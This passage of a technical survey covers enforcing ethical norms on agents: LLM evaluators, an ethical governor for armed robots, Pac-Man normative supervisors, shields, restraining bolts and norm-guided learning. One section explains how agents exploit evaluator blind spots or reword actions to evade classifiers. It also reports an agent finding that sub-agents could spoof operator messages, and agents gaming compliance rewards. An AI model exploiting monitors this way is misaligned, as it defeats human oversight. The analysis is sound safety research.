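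In practice, the research would probably never reach the rules, because the language model would give it a low score. The score matters because it determines whether Springdrift consults the rules at all. With five features, an action with the worst possible rating on one and no other fault has a D′ of 25/125 = 0.20, so Springdrift accepts it without consulting the file. Separate text filters catch some of these cases, such as leaked passwords, but a serious fault of an unexpected kind could get through.

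Brady ran all 7,056 possible comparisons between propositions and found that the rules always gave the same result for the same input. This test takes the language model's scores as given, so it doesn't show whether they are right.

### Shared errors and exploitation

An agent's search for reward steers it toward its evaluator's mistakes. Suppose the evaluator misses 10% of bad actions, roughly the rate for Mujtaba and colleagues' classifiers. An agent with one tempting bad option gets it past the evaluator 10% of the time. If it has 20 such options and the errors are independent, the chance that the evaluator misses at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The same evaluator therefore protects less against an agent that can think of more options, even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive.

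Jiminy Cricket shows how much misconduct an imperfect evaluator can let through. Replacing the classifier with the annotators' labels reduced immorality from 1.90 to 0.13, so about 93% of the misconduct that remained under the classifier was avoidable. The experiment doesn't show how much of that misconduct came from the agent learning to exploit the classifier's errors. To find out, researchers could compare how often the classifier misses a trained agent's bad actions with how often it misses a random agent's.

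An agent can evade a classifier by rewording its actions. If the classifier flags "steal the egg" but not "take the egg", and the game accepts both, an agent will learn to type the second. Language-model agents have even more freedom to do this, because they may write the description that the evaluator reads.

There is little direct evidence on how consistent verdicts are when the input is reworded. The best evidence comes from Delphi's bias test, where changing "have the right" to "should have the right" reduced disagreement from 1.3% to 0.2%, so at least 89 of the 8,094 statements received a different verdict. The change also affects meaning, since the first version can be read as a claim about how the world is. The tests of COMPASS did not include reworded requests.

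Another problem is that an evaluator may share the agent's errors. Suppose an agent proposes something harmful in 5% of cases and its evaluator misses 10% of harmful proposals. If their errors are unrelated, 0.5% of all cases end in harm, but the figure is 5% if the evaluator has exactly the same blind spots as the agent, because it then catches none of the harmful proposals. Two language models with similar training data are likely to fall somewhere in between. COMPASS's four judges may also share errors, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

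Springdrift defends against a related danger, that a malicious message takes over the language model doing the scoring. It hides random code words in the model's input and rejects the message if they appear in the output. This can detect a takeover, but not a blind spot that the agent and the evaluator share. During a 23-day trial, the agent also discovered that its sub-agents could send it messages that appeared to come from the operator, whose messages go through fewer checks. Brady then fixed this vulnerability.

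Jiminy Cricket and MACHIAVELLI can expose shared errors and exploitation because people labelled the games independently of the classifiers. An evaluator in real use has no such labels, so its operators would need people to label a sample of the agent's actions, including actions the evaluator approved.

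## Checking each action before it is carried out

The simplest way to enforce a verdict is a run-time filter, which checks each action just before the agent carries it out. Engineers can add one to an agent that has finished learning, whether the verdicts come from rules, arguments or a trained classifier.

### The ethical governor

According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), the ethical governor is generally credited as the first implementation of ethical reasoning in a machine. Arkin, Ulam and Duncan developed it for armed robots (*An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, 2009) and named it after the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the engine within safe limits.

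The governor sits between the robot's control system and its actuators. It receives a proposed use of force, data about the surroundings, an estimate of how certain the robot is about its target, and a set of constraints. Each constraint forbids or requires the use of force under stated conditions. Long-term memory holds the laws of war, and short-term memory holds the rules of engagement for the mission.

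The governor then goes through four steps:

1. It turns the data into logical statements, such as "the target is close to a cultural landmark".
2. It checks the prohibitions, and blocks the attack if even one of them applies.
3. It checks the obligations, and blocks the attack if none of them applies. The robot may therefore use lethal force only when its orders require it.
4. It looks for the least destructive way to attack. Starting with the most effective weapon, it compares the firing positions that break no prohibition and picks the one with the least expected damage. If that is still too much for the target's military importance, it tries a less effective weapon. If no weapon is left, it gives up.

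The output is either a permitted attack or no attack. When the governor blocks an attack, it reports the reason to the robot's planning system, so that the robot or a human commander can choose another course.

Missing information has opposite effects in the second and third steps. If the robot lacks evidence for an obligation, it does not fire. But if its map leaves out a museum, the robot does not apply the prohibition on attacking near cultural landmarks, and the attack can go ahead.

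The design also relies on the robot to tell combatants from civilians, which Arkin and colleagues call a major assumption of their research. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) objects that fighters in asymmetric wars may not wear uniforms, and that even people find the distinction very hard. The governor blocks action when the robot's certainty is below a threshold, but this doesn't prevent mistakes the robot makes with high certainty. Arkin and colleagues built their prototype in a simulation environment, so it can't show how well a robot would identify people in a real war.

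Later versions of the governor have peaceful uses. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* describes a 2017 version by Shim and Arkin that monitors how a patient with Parkinson's disease and a caregiver treat each other. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) proposes a version for robots that handle objects. This version combines a numerical estimate of ethical risk with symbolic rules.

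### Simulating the consequences of an action

The ethical layer predicts the outcome of each option and judges it. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) tested it in *An architecture for ethical robots* with the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics: a robot must not injure a human or let one come to harm; it must obey humans, unless this conflicts with the first law; and it must protect itself, unless this conflicts with either of the others. Vanderelst and Winfield don't expect these laws to suit many real robots, if any. They also used the ethical layer for their "dark side" experiments.

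The robot shared a small arena with a second robot that stood in for a human. The arena had two marked positions, A and B, and the researchers could declare either one dangerous. About once a second, the layer went through five steps:

1. It guessed from the direction of the human's gaze whether the human was heading for A or B, and assumed a straight path.
2. It listed the robot's options, which were to go to A, to B or, if the human was moving, to one of three points on the human's path.
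3. It simulated each option to find out where both would end up. It assumed that they would stop if they came within half a metre of each other.
4. It scored each final position with the same formula as in the shell game, from about 0.08 on the dangerous spot to nearly 1 far away from it. If the human was safe and had given no order, it added the robot's own score to the human's. Otherwise, only the human's score counted.
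5. As in the shell game, it enforced the best option only if the totals differed enough.

In four experiments, the robot behaved as the laws require. When its initial goal was a dangerous position, it went to the safe one instead, unless the human ordered it to go to the dangerous one. When the human walked towards danger, the robot stepped in the way, even if it had an order to go elsewhere. It carried out that order once the human had stopped.

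The layer doesn't score obedience. An order only removes the robot's own safety from the total. If the human is standing still, all options then have the same total, so the layer doesn't intervene and the robot's ordinary controller follows the order.

Vanderelst and Winfield then added a second human and made both positions dangerous. The robot went to help the slower walker, who was further from danger, and the researchers had not foreseen this. The scoring formula explains it. Suppose the robot can stop the slower walker 1 metre from danger or the faster one 0.3 metres from it, and that the person it doesn't stop reaches the dangerous spot:

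- Stopping the slower walker scores 1.00 + 0.08 = 1.08.
- Stopping the faster walker scores 0.62 + 0.08 = 0.70.

The robot might have been able to stop the faster walker first and then the slower one, perhaps half a metre from danger. That plan would score 0.62 + 0.92 = 1.54, but the layer scores only one action at a time, so it never evaluates the plan. Vanderelst and Winfield suggest using formal verification to find such faults before a robot goes into service.

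### The normative supervisor

Neufeld and colleagues call their Pac-Man filter a *normative supervisor*. At every step of the game, it derives its verdicts in defeasible deontic logic, removes the forbidden moves and lets the task policy pick the best of the rest. The full control loop adds two cases to this outline:

- If a move is obligatory, the supervisor passes on only that move.
- If every available move is forbidden, it looks for the least bad one and saves a report of the position.

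To find the least bad move, the supervisor takes each available move in turn, adds the assumption that this move is obligatory, and runs the prover again. The prover's log shows which rules the move would obey and which it would break:

score = rules complied with − rules violated

The supervisor forwards the move with the highest score, or several moves if they tie. In one recorded position, a scared ghost was directly east of Pac-Man and another was around a corner to the northwest. Stopping, moving east and moving west all risked eating a ghost. Neufeld and colleagues then added a contrary-to-duty obligation requiring Pac-Man to be standing still if it eats a ghost. With this obligation added, moving broke two norms and stopping broke only one, so the supervisor recommended stopping.

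This score gives every rule the same weight, so breaking a rule that protects a life counts no more than breaking a parking rule. The score also depends on how people write the rules, because splitting one ban into two rules doubles the ban's influence.

In the 2022 experiments, each agent trained on 250 games and then played 1,000. The "hungry" policy learned to hunt scared ghosts, while the "safe" policy learned to avoid all ghosts because its training did not distinguish scared ghosts from dangerous ones.

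| Norms | Policy | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | hungry | 90.9% | 1608 | 1.74 |
| None | safe | 90.5% | 1208 | 0.07 |
| Eat no ghosts | hungry | 90.7% | 1210 | 0.04 |
| Eat no ghosts | safe | 91.4% | 1217 | 0.02 |
| Eat no blue ghosts | hungry | 89.3% | 1344 | 0.79, all orange |
| Eat no ghosts and avoid power pellets | hungry | 13.9% | 28 | 0 |

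The ban lowered the hungry agent's average score by 398 points, about 340 of which it would have earned by eating ghosts. Without any supervisor, the safe policy ate almost as few ghosts as the hungry agent did under the ban, so changing what the learner could perceive had nearly the same effect as the ban. But that change requires training a new policy, while the supervisor works with the existing one.

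The supervisor was also fast. On an ordinary laptop, the prover took 1.1 milliseconds on average and 97 milliseconds at most. Finding the least bad move took 45.6 milliseconds on average and 114 milliseconds at most. The theories tested rarely had more than 50 rules.

The last row of the table shows a drawback of leaving the norms out of the policy. Neufeld and colleagues forbade Pac-Man to enter the cells with power pellets, so that the ghosts would never become scared. Pac-Man ate no ghosts but lost most of its games. Sometimes the ghosts trapped it against a forbidden cell. At other times, the policy kept ranking the move into the forbidden cell first and stopping second, so Pac-Man stood still until the situation changed or a ghost ate it. Dargasz's delivery robot got stuck at a blocked bridge for the same reason.

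### Duties that override the robot's plan

The governor and the supervisor can only choose among the actions that the agent proposes, but a care robot may need to do something it had not planned. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with SLEEC@run.time, where SLEEC stands for "social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural". The system takes the current situation as input instead of a proposed action, and outputs a duty that overrides the robot's planned tasks.

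Their example is a robot that helps patients with diabetes to exercise and keep to a diet. One of its nine rules has three exceptions:

- If the patient is not exercising, show the next exercise after one minute,
- unless the patient did too few repetitions, in which case encourage them,
- unless the robot has already encouraged them, in which case ask them how to continue,
- unless the exercises have caused physical problems, in which case suspend the session and alert a nurse.

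A monitor turns sensor readings into conditions (for example, a room at 26°C or above counts as too warm). An enforcer applies the rules, and an executor translates the resulting duties into tasks for the robot. People can replace the rules while the robot is running.

The exceptions are nested, so each one applies only if all the earlier conditions hold. If a patient completes every repetition and then feels pain, the condition "too few repetitions" is false, so under the rule, the robot shows the next exercise. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order to keep the robot's response proportionate. They leave severe physical problems to the robot's ordinary program, so in those cases the patient's safety depends on a program that the ethical rules don't cover.

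In 750 tests with random conditions, the system always imposed the duties that the rules required. The tests ran on a TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot, with simulated sensor readings and actions. Because the expected answers came from the same rules, the tests show that the software applies the rules correctly, but not that the rules are good. Four academic experts on such rules reviewed the rules, and their comments led to several changes.

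On average, the robot received its duty 76.1 milliseconds after a change in the situation, and the longest delay was 104 milliseconds. Applying the rules took 1.68 milliseconds of this, and most of the rest went on communication between components and other processing. These delays are negligible for a care robot, though a taxi at 50 km/h would travel about a metre in 76 milliseconds. The time needed to apply the rules grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, and averaged 15 milliseconds for a rule set about as large as a published one with 39 rules.

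De Sanctis and colleagues also tried the exercise rule on a humanoid robot called ARI, which responded correctly. This prototype does not yet handle time limits, such as the one-minute rest before the next exercise.

### Legal moves that lead into a dead end

A filter can evaluate each action correctly and still let the agent reach a position where every move is forbidden. Suppose Pac-Man is at (5, 5), where an east-west corridor meets a passage to the north. Scared ghosts are at (8, 5) and (3, 5). The filter forbids any move that would leave a scared ghost within one step of Pac-Man's new cell.

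Moving west is therefore illegal, but moving east or north is legal. The cell to the east contains a food pellet, so moving there earns 10 − 1 = 9 points. The cell to the north is empty, so moving there loses 1 point. The supervisor passes both moves to the policy, which goes east.

If the ghosts now move to (7, 5) and (4, 5), Pac-Man has these options:

| First move | Stop | North | South | East | West |
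|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East, to (6, 5) | illegal | wall | wall | illegal | illegal |
| North, to (5, 6) | legal | legal | illegal | wall | wall |

After the better-rewarded move, every option is illegal. After the duller one, Pac-Man can stop or continue north.

The supervisor misses this because the norm concerns eating a ghost, and moving east could not by itself lead to that. The check covers only the present position and one move, so it doesn't consider which moves will be legal on the next turn.

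The policy can lead Pac-Man into positions that the filter can't handle, because it learned its Q-values when eating ghosts still earned points. The Q-value of moving east, for example, may include the chance of earning 200 points for a ghost. Neufeld and colleagues saw signs of this problem when they allowed Pac-Man to eat any number of ghosts once it had eaten one. It broke the ban 55 times in 1,000 games and ate 97 ghosts, compared with 43 under the plain ban. They believe the extra points taught the policy to get into positions where it couldn't avoid eating a ghost.

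Dead ends can also be too rare to show up in a short test. In the first version of the experiment, from 2021, Neufeld and colleagues tested the hungry agent under the ban for 100 games, and it ate no ghosts.

Neufeld and colleagues later proved that vegan Pac-Man has only two kinds of dead end. Either Pac-Man has two ways out and a ghost threatens each, or it is in a blind alley and a ghost blocks the only exit. A norm against entering blind alleys can prevent the second kind, since the alleys don't move. The first kind depends on where both ghosts are, so a fixed list of dangerous places can't cover it without closing off large parts of the maze. When they tried closing off whole regions around the power pellets, Pac-Man lost every game because it couldn't reach all the food. They conclude that the agent needs some way of planning ahead.

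### Shields that work backwards from danger

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) deals with dead ends by computing the filter, or *shield*, before the agent starts to learn. This requires two inputs, the first of which is a safety rule in temporal logic, which has operators such as G ("always") and X ("at the next step"). For a water tank that must never run dry or overflow, part of the rule is G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100). The second input is a coarse model of what can happen in the environment, and it does not need to include probabilities.

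The method treats safety as a game between the agent and its environment, which the agent loses if it ever enters an unsafe state. The *winning region* W contains the states from which the agent can stay safe for ever, whatever the environment does. The standard way to find it has three steps:

1. Start with all the safe states.
2. Remove every state in which the environment could leave the agent without any action that leads to a remaining state.
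3. Repeat until there is nothing more to remove.

The shield then permits these actions:

allowed(g, l) = { a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W }

Here g is the current state of the game, l is the latest observation, and δ gives the state that follows action a. By construction, every state in W has an action that leads to a state in W. So if the model is correct, an agent that starts in W never reaches a dead end.

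The water tank in this example holds 100 litres, and up to 2 litres flow in per second while the valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds, so opening it could add 6 litres before it can close again. The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, although a filter that checked only the next second would allow it.

In the Pac-Man example, the same computation would discard the position between the two ghosts, because every move from it is illegal. It would then forbid the move east, which could lead there. It would allow the move north only if the ghosts could not corner Pac-Man later on that route.

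Engineers can place a shield before the policy to give it a list of safe actions, or after the policy to replace an unsafe choice. A shield placed after the policy also works with one that has already been trained. If the agent is still learning, it can either receive a penalty for the unsafe choice or treat the reward for the replacement action as if the unsafe choice had earned it. Neither method guarantees that the policy will be safe without the shield, so the shield has to stay in place.

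The shield's guarantee covers only environments that fit the model, and the tank would stop fitting it if more than 2 litres per second flowed in. Alshiekh and colleagues' construction therefore counts this case as a win for the agent. In their water-tank game, the agent can't lose after that, so the shield would stop blocking any actions just when caution is most necessary. A designer could instead make the system switch to a safe default or call for help.

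Planning for the worst case can also make a shield very restrictive. Pac-Man's ghosts move at random, but the shield accounts for every move they might make. If they could corner Pac-Man after it eats a power pellet, the shield would forbid power pellets, like the norm under which Pac-Man won only 13.9% of its games. An agent that trained with the shield might do better, since it could learn other routes. Newer work relaxes the requirement that safety be certain, including *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) and *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

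Neufeld and colleagues object to using shields for ethics on two grounds. A shield is fixed before the agent starts work, whereas their supervisor can take account of norms that change during operation. They also argue that linear temporal logic cannot properly express a duty that arises from breaking another duty. Both points favour the supervisor for complex norms, but it does not protect against dead ends as a shield does.

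### Scoring whole trajectories

Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Conscience*, argue that agents can cause harm through a series of decisions that each look acceptable. They propose to judge a *trajectory*, which is a whole sequence of states and actions. Each norm i has a function φᵢ, which is negative if the agent violates the norm and more negative for worse violations. With αᵢ as the weight of norm i, the total violation at one step is

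Ψ(x, u) = Σ αᵢ max(0, −φᵢ(x, u))

where x is the state and u is the action. The score of a trajectory combines these violations with the task rewards R over the next H steps:

J = E[ Σ γᵏ (Rₖ − β Ψₖ) ], for k = 0 to H

E is the expected value, γ is the discount factor, and β sets how heavily violations count. Batzorig and colleagues also keep a running, discounted total of past violations, which they call "mechanical guilt".

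This score can detect the dead end in the Pac-Man example. Suppose that each ghost approaches with a probability of one half, so moving east leads to the dead end a quarter of the time, and that Pac-Man then always eats a ghost. Suppose also that there is no discounting, that eating a ghost counts as a violation of size 1, and that there are no other pellets nearby. Over two steps, the scores are:

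- East: 9 + ¼ × (199 − β) + ¾ × (−1) = 58 − β/4
- North: −1 − 1 = −2

The agent chooses north only if β is greater than 240. It can foresee the violation, but as with any penalty on the reward, whether it avoids the violation depends on how heavily violations are weighted against points. A shield, by contrast, would forbid the move east no matter how many points it earned.

The filter that Batzorig and colleagues actually set out is simpler. It takes the policy's action u_base and corrects it as follows:

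u* = the action u that minimises ‖u − u_base‖² + η Ψ(x, u)

The first term keeps the correction small, and η sets the strength of the norms. The formula covers only one step, which Batzorig and colleagues describe as the H = 0 case of their trajectory score. In the example, moving east has Ψ = 0, so the filter leaves the move unchanged and Pac-Man enters the dead end. Mechanical guilt rises only after the violation. Batzorig and colleagues mention a version that plans several steps ahead as a possible extension.

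The filter doesn't always enforce a norm within a single step either. Suppose a policy proposes driving at 60 km/h where the limit is 50, and Ψ is the excess speed. The filter then minimises (u − 60)² + η(u − 50) for speeds above the limit, which gives u = 60 − η/2. With η = 10, the car still drives at 55 km/h. It keeps to the limit only if η is at least 20.

In the main experiment, four simulated agents crossed a shared space to reach their own goals. Without the filter, they came too close to each other in 18.7% of time steps. A filter with norms for each agent separately reduced this only to 17.9%, but adding norms about the distance between pairs of agents reduced it to 3.1%. A further norm against collective deadlock brought it to 2.4%, while the share of completed tasks fell from 96.4% to 91.5%.

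These results support including norms about how agents interact. They provide little evidence about the value of judging trajectories, because the experiment did not compare a filter that looks ahead with one that doesn't. Batzorig and colleagues leave comparisons with shields and ethical governors to future work. A version that looked further ahead would need to predict how the other agents will move. It could use a model of the environment, as a shield does, or learn from experience how many violations tend to follow each action.

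## Teaching the learner through rewards and violation counts

If the learner receives the verdicts during training, it can learn to avoid the dead ends that a run-time filter misses. Designers can either add the verdict to the task reward, so that the agent still learns a single Q-function, or have the agent learn a second Q-function that estimates violations.

### Rewards inferred from ordinary behaviour

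Wu and Lin (2017), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tried to spare designers from writing norms. Their method, *ethics shaping*, assumes that most people behave ethically whatever they are doing. A shopping robot could then use records of people jogging or strolling to learn to help a lost child, even if the records include no shoppers.

The method turns the records into a human policy, Pr_H(a | s), which is the probability that a person takes action a in state s. It compares this with the agent's current probability, Pr_Q(a | s), and changes the task reward accordingly:

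- If people hardly ever take the action and the agent is more likely to take it than they are, the agent receives a penalty of c_n × D.
- If people nearly always take the action and the agent is less likely to take it than they are, the agent receives a bonus of c_p × D.
- In all other cases, the reward stays the same.

The designer chooses c_n, c_p and the thresholds for "hardly ever" and "nearly always". D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

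D = Σ Pr_Q(a | s) ln [ Pr_Q(a | s) / Pr_H(a | s) ]

The thresholds are meant to separate ethics from habit. For example, if 40% of people turn left at a corner, there is no limit on how often the agent can turn left.

Suppose people step over a baby on the floor 2% of the time and otherwise walk around it, while an untrained agent steps over it 60% of the time. Then D is about 1.68, and with c_n = 10 the penalty is 16.8. When the agent steps over the baby only 10% of the time, D falls to about 0.08 and the penalty to 0.8. The penalty therefore depends on how far the agent's current behavior differs from people's, not on how much harm the action does. If stepping over the baby saves time worth 2 points, an agent that rarely does it can still gain more from the action than it loses to the penalty.

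In one experiment, a robot crossed a 10-by-10 room to fetch milk. It earned 20 points for the milk and lost 1 point per step. The room held sixteen babies, five of them crying. Entering a crying baby's cell comforted it and entering a quiet baby's cell hurt it, but neither affected the task reward. There were 48,620 shortest routes, so the robot had many ways to behave well without losing time. With ethics shaping, it learned to avoid the quiet babies and comfort the crying ones, and the extra goals did not slow its learning much. It comforted more babies than the "humans" in the data because it planned a route through several crying babies, while the humans reacted only to babies next to them.

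However, these humans were simulated. They walked at random and followed the two rules about babies 95% of the time. The experiment shows that the method can recover rules already in the data. Real records would also contain common offences and probably very few emergencies.

### One judge for each moral value

AJAR, an earlier framework by Alcaraz and colleagues, derives its rewards from explicit arguments. It uses a set of judges, each responsible for one moral value. A judge's arguments can count for the agent's conduct, against it, or neither way. For example, under the value of environmental sustainability, "low gas emissions" counts for the conduct and "high gas emissions" counts against it. The neutral argument "not often activated" is used only to attack "high gas emissions".

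After each action, the judge keeps the arguments that fit the new state, computes the grounded extension and counts the accepted arguments on each side. One possible score is:

J = pros / (pros + cons), or ½ if there are none of either

Two accepted arguments in favour and one against give a score of 2/3. The formula gives every argument the same weight, so splitting one favourable argument into two can raise a score from 1/2 to 2/3. A score of 1/2 is also ambiguous because it can mean either that the arguments are balanced or that none applied.

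An aggregation function then combines the judges' scores with the task reward, and the agent learns from the result. The designer's choice of function can determine what the agent does. Suppose one action has a task reward of 0.9 and a moral score of 0.2, while another has 0.5 for both. If the function takes the average, the first action scores higher, at 0.55 to 0.50. If it takes the minimum, the second scores higher, at 0.5 to 0.2. Alcaraz acknowledges that the aggregation is somewhat arbitrary. The later π-NoCCHIO architecture keeps violations separate from the task reward.

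### Why rewarding compliance can backfire

Some norms concern a whole course of events. To check whether a merchant reached the market before sunset, for example, an evaluator has to remember what happened earlier. De Giacomo and colleagues developed a method for such requirements called the *restraining bolt*, after the device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*. It works in three steps:

1. The designer writes each requirement as a formula in temporal logic and assigns it a reward.
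2. A program converts the formula into an automaton, a small machine whose state records everything about the past that matters for this requirement.
3. The learner adds the automaton's state to its own description of the situation, and receives the extra reward whenever the automaton shows that the formula holds.

The third step is what makes ordinary Q-learning possible, because the extended state again contains all the information that the reward depends on.

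Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (2024), found that rewarding an agent for complying with a norm can fail when the norm is conditional. For example, an agent complies with "at a tree, do not cut wood" whenever it is away from trees, so it collects the reward almost all the time. In their experiments, agents prolonged their journeys and got stuck in cycles to collect more.

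They show the problem with a merchant who gathers wood and ore and carries them to market. The merchant earns 50 points for each item it gathers and 100 for each one it delivers. The discount factor is 0.9, and r is the reward for each step that complies with the ban on cutting wood. The merchant has three courses to choose from:

- It can obey the ban and deliver only ore.
- It can break the ban and deliver both ore and wood. Obeying is better than this only if r is above 50 + 100 × 0.9⁶, or 103.14.
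- It can stay in a dangerous area where bandits attack it, and make 15 futile attempts to escape while collecting r each time. Obeying and finishing the journey is better than this only if r is below 59.99.

No value of r meets both conditions.

Neufeld and colleagues' *normative restraining bolt* punishes violations instead. Its formula describes a violation, such as "at some point, the merchant is at a tree and cuts wood". The automaton resets after each violation, so the agent loses r points every time one occurs. In the same example, any penalty above 103.14 makes the merchant obey. The penalty has no upper limit, because waiting among the bandits no longer earns anything.

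An exception is a second formula whose reward cancels the penalty. The researchers tested three sets of norms in a larger merchant world, with 5,000 training episodes each:

| Norms | Rewards | What the merchant learned |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid dangerous areas; if attacked in one, give up your goods | −5 and −120 per breach | It gave up its goods in the first area, which it could not avoid, and went around the second |
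| Do not cut wood, unless you have none | −100 per breach, +100 if the exception applies | It cut wood once |
| Reach the market before sunset | −50 per breach | It took a shorter but less profitable route |

A penalty has to outweigh whatever the agent would gain from the breach, so its size depends on the task as much as on the norm. In the first row, the penalty for keeping the goods is 24 times the penalty for entering the area, but that ratio doesn't measure how much worse keeping them is. Neufeld and colleagues found their penalties by trial and error.

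### Calculating weights that guarantee compliance

In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026) calculate the weights instead. Each moral value has its own reward function, and the designer ranks the values. The agent's own task counts as one of these values, called "achievement". As Knoks and Slavkovik explain, this ranking puts the rewards in a lexicographic order. The algorithm then looks for weights that combine the rewards into a single sum, so that an ordinary learner maximising that sum will respect the ranking.

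Dargasz describes the result as an *ethical embedding*. It is a decision problem with a single reward in which every optimal policy is also ethically optimal. The main theorem, which *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* restates for one ethical objective, covers two kinds of policy:

- An *ethical* policy achieves the best possible ethical value from every state.
- An *ethical-optimal* policy earns the most task reward of all the ethical policies.

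The theorem is that if at least one ethical policy exists, there is a weight for which every policy that maximises the weighted sum is ethical-optimal.

Three actions from an example by Alcaraz show how such a weight works. Let w be the penalty for one expected violation:

| Action | Expected violations | Reward | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 20 | 20 − w |
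| C | 0.2 | 15 | 15 − 0.2w |

B and C are equal when 20 − w = 15 − 0.2w, which gives w = 6.25. C and A are equal when w = 25. The agent therefore chooses B if the weight is below 6.25, C if it is between 6.25 and 25, and A if it is higher.

Each of these actions is best for some weight, so it lies on the *convex hull* of the options. The exact method computes the hull of whole policies, then uses linear programming to find weights that select the policy the ranking requires.

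Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues illustrate their method with an autonomous vehicle and the values of safety, achievement and comfort. The vehicle learned to act in line with these values, and its behaviour changed when they were ranked differently. The designer therefore still makes the main moral decision by ranking the values, which includes deciding how high to place the vehicle's own task.

The guarantee applies to optimal policies, so a learner that stops short of the optimum could still violate a norm. It also depends on the reward functions representing the values correctly. The main practical obstacle is computing power. Neufeld and colleagues report in their 2026 paper that, in an earlier study with a fairly small environment, finding exact weights for just two norms took up to 256 GB of memory. They consider the calculation infeasible for Pac-Man.

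### A second Q-function for violations

*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* introduces *norm-guided reinforcement learning*, in which the agent learns one Q-function from the task reward and another from penalties for forbidden actions. The normative supervisor checks each action during training. The agent receives a penalty if the supervisor's theorem prover finds the action forbidden, and 0 otherwise. People can then see how many violations the second Q-function predicts for an action, which they couldn't see from a single combined estimate.

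The paper tests two ways of choosing an action. One adds the two Q-values together, with a weight on violations, and the other is lexicographic selection, which compares actions on violations first. The paper also proves that the size of the penalty doesn't affect which policies are ethical, because doubling it doubles the total for every policy and leaves their order unchanged. The size therefore makes no difference under lexicographic selection. In a weighted sum, however, doubling the penalty has the same effect as doubling the weight, so someone still has to choose how heavily violations count.

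The first test used a tiny Pac-Man maze with one ghost and 11 food pellets. The agents trained on 9,000 games and then played 1,000. Both ways of choosing actions produced the same policy, so the table lists them together as "norm-guided".

| Agent | Run-time filter | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | no | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Task reward only | yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
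| Norm-guided | no | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Norm-guided | yes | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

The filter and norm-guided training worked best together. The filter alone stopped the violations, but the policy played badly because it had never learned to play without eating ghosts. Norm-guided training alone improved the agent's play, but the agent still ate a ghost in about one game in seven. With both, the agent won most often and ate only one ghost in 1,000 games, by accident, when Pac-Man reached a power pellet and a ghost at the same moment.

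In a larger maze with two ghosts, the agent had to approximate its Q-functions from features of the game, such as the number of ghosts nearby. The agent with the weighted sum ate 34 ghosts in 1,000 games. An agent with only the task reward and a filter ate 43, and one that combined norm-guided training with a filter ate 21. The agent with lexicographic selection stayed in its starting position, where it had no chance of eating a ghost.

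Another limitation appeared when the norms permitted eating blue ghosts. The verdicts were correct, but the norm-guided agent kept avoiding both ghosts because its features didn't include their colours, so it couldn't tell them apart. When the designer added a separate feature for each colour, the agent ate 0.813 blue ghosts per game and 0.020 orange ones.

Norm-guided learning also has trouble with contrary-to-duty obligations. If the agent must do one thing, the logic forbids every alternative, and each receives the same penalty. In the cottage puzzle, a white fence and a green fence would receive the same penalty, so an owner who builds a fence anyway would have no incentive to paint it white. The paper suggests penalties that increase with the number of norms the agent breaks.

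### Training the π-NoCCHIO taxi

π-NoCCHIO also has two Q-functions, Q_R for rewards and Q_V for violations, but its verdicts come from the judge that hears the stakeholders' arguments. The judge sends the learner a single total for all the norms, but Alcaraz notes that designers could instead give each norm its own weight, or send a separate signal for each norm.

The driverless taxi's choice between stopping on the road and driving to the parking spot shows how Q_V develops. With the learning rate from the experiments, 0.05, and no later violations, the estimates change as follows:

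1. Before training, Q_V is 0 for all four actions.
2. The taxi stops on the road next to a car park, and the judge returns −1. Q_V for stopping falls to −0.05. After 14 such stops it is about −0.51, and after 90 it is about −0.99.
3. Driving at 70 km/h breaks the speed limit, so its Q_V also approaches −1. For driving at 30 or 50 km/h, Q_V remains 0.
4. Lexicographic selection now rules out stopping and driving at 70 km/h. The taxi picks the more rewarding of the other two actions and drives to the parking spot at 50 km/h.

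In Q-learning, the estimate for an action includes the best value available in the next state. If Q_R takes this maximum over all actions, it will include rewards from speeding later, even though the taxi will not speed. A designer can avoid this by using Q_R's value for the action that lexicographic selection would choose.

Discounting can also distort Q_V. With a discount factor of 0.9, a violation ten steps away counts 35% as much as one now, so an agent that cannot avoid a violation would postpone it. Alcaraz therefore recommends a factor of 1 for Q_V when every episode ends after a limited time. The taxi experiments used 0.99.

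### The taxi experiments

The taxi drives on a 10-by-10 grid of roads, pavements and walls, and each move is either slow or fast. Its task is to pick up a passenger and take them to a building, which earns 100 points. In Taxi-A, the taxi loses 1 point for each slow move and 0.5 for each fast one. One passenger is waiting on the road and another at a parking spot, and the taxi loses 5 extra points if it picks up the one at the parking spot. Three norms forbid driving on the pavement, speeding, and stopping on the road, and the last two have exceptions.

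Alcaraz trained the taxi for 2 million steps, which took about ten minutes on a laptop:

- **Taxi-A:** The taxi soon learned to avoid violations and scored 77 points, 2 fewer than the highest score possible without a violation. It couldn't tell from its observations when morning was about to turn into day, so it wasted time stepping back before it collected the passenger.
- **Taxi-B:** This version removes the cost of time until the taxi has a passenger, and adds a reward for the pick-up. The taxi reached the maximum of 140.5 without a violation, partly by waiting for the evening, when it had an excuse to speed.
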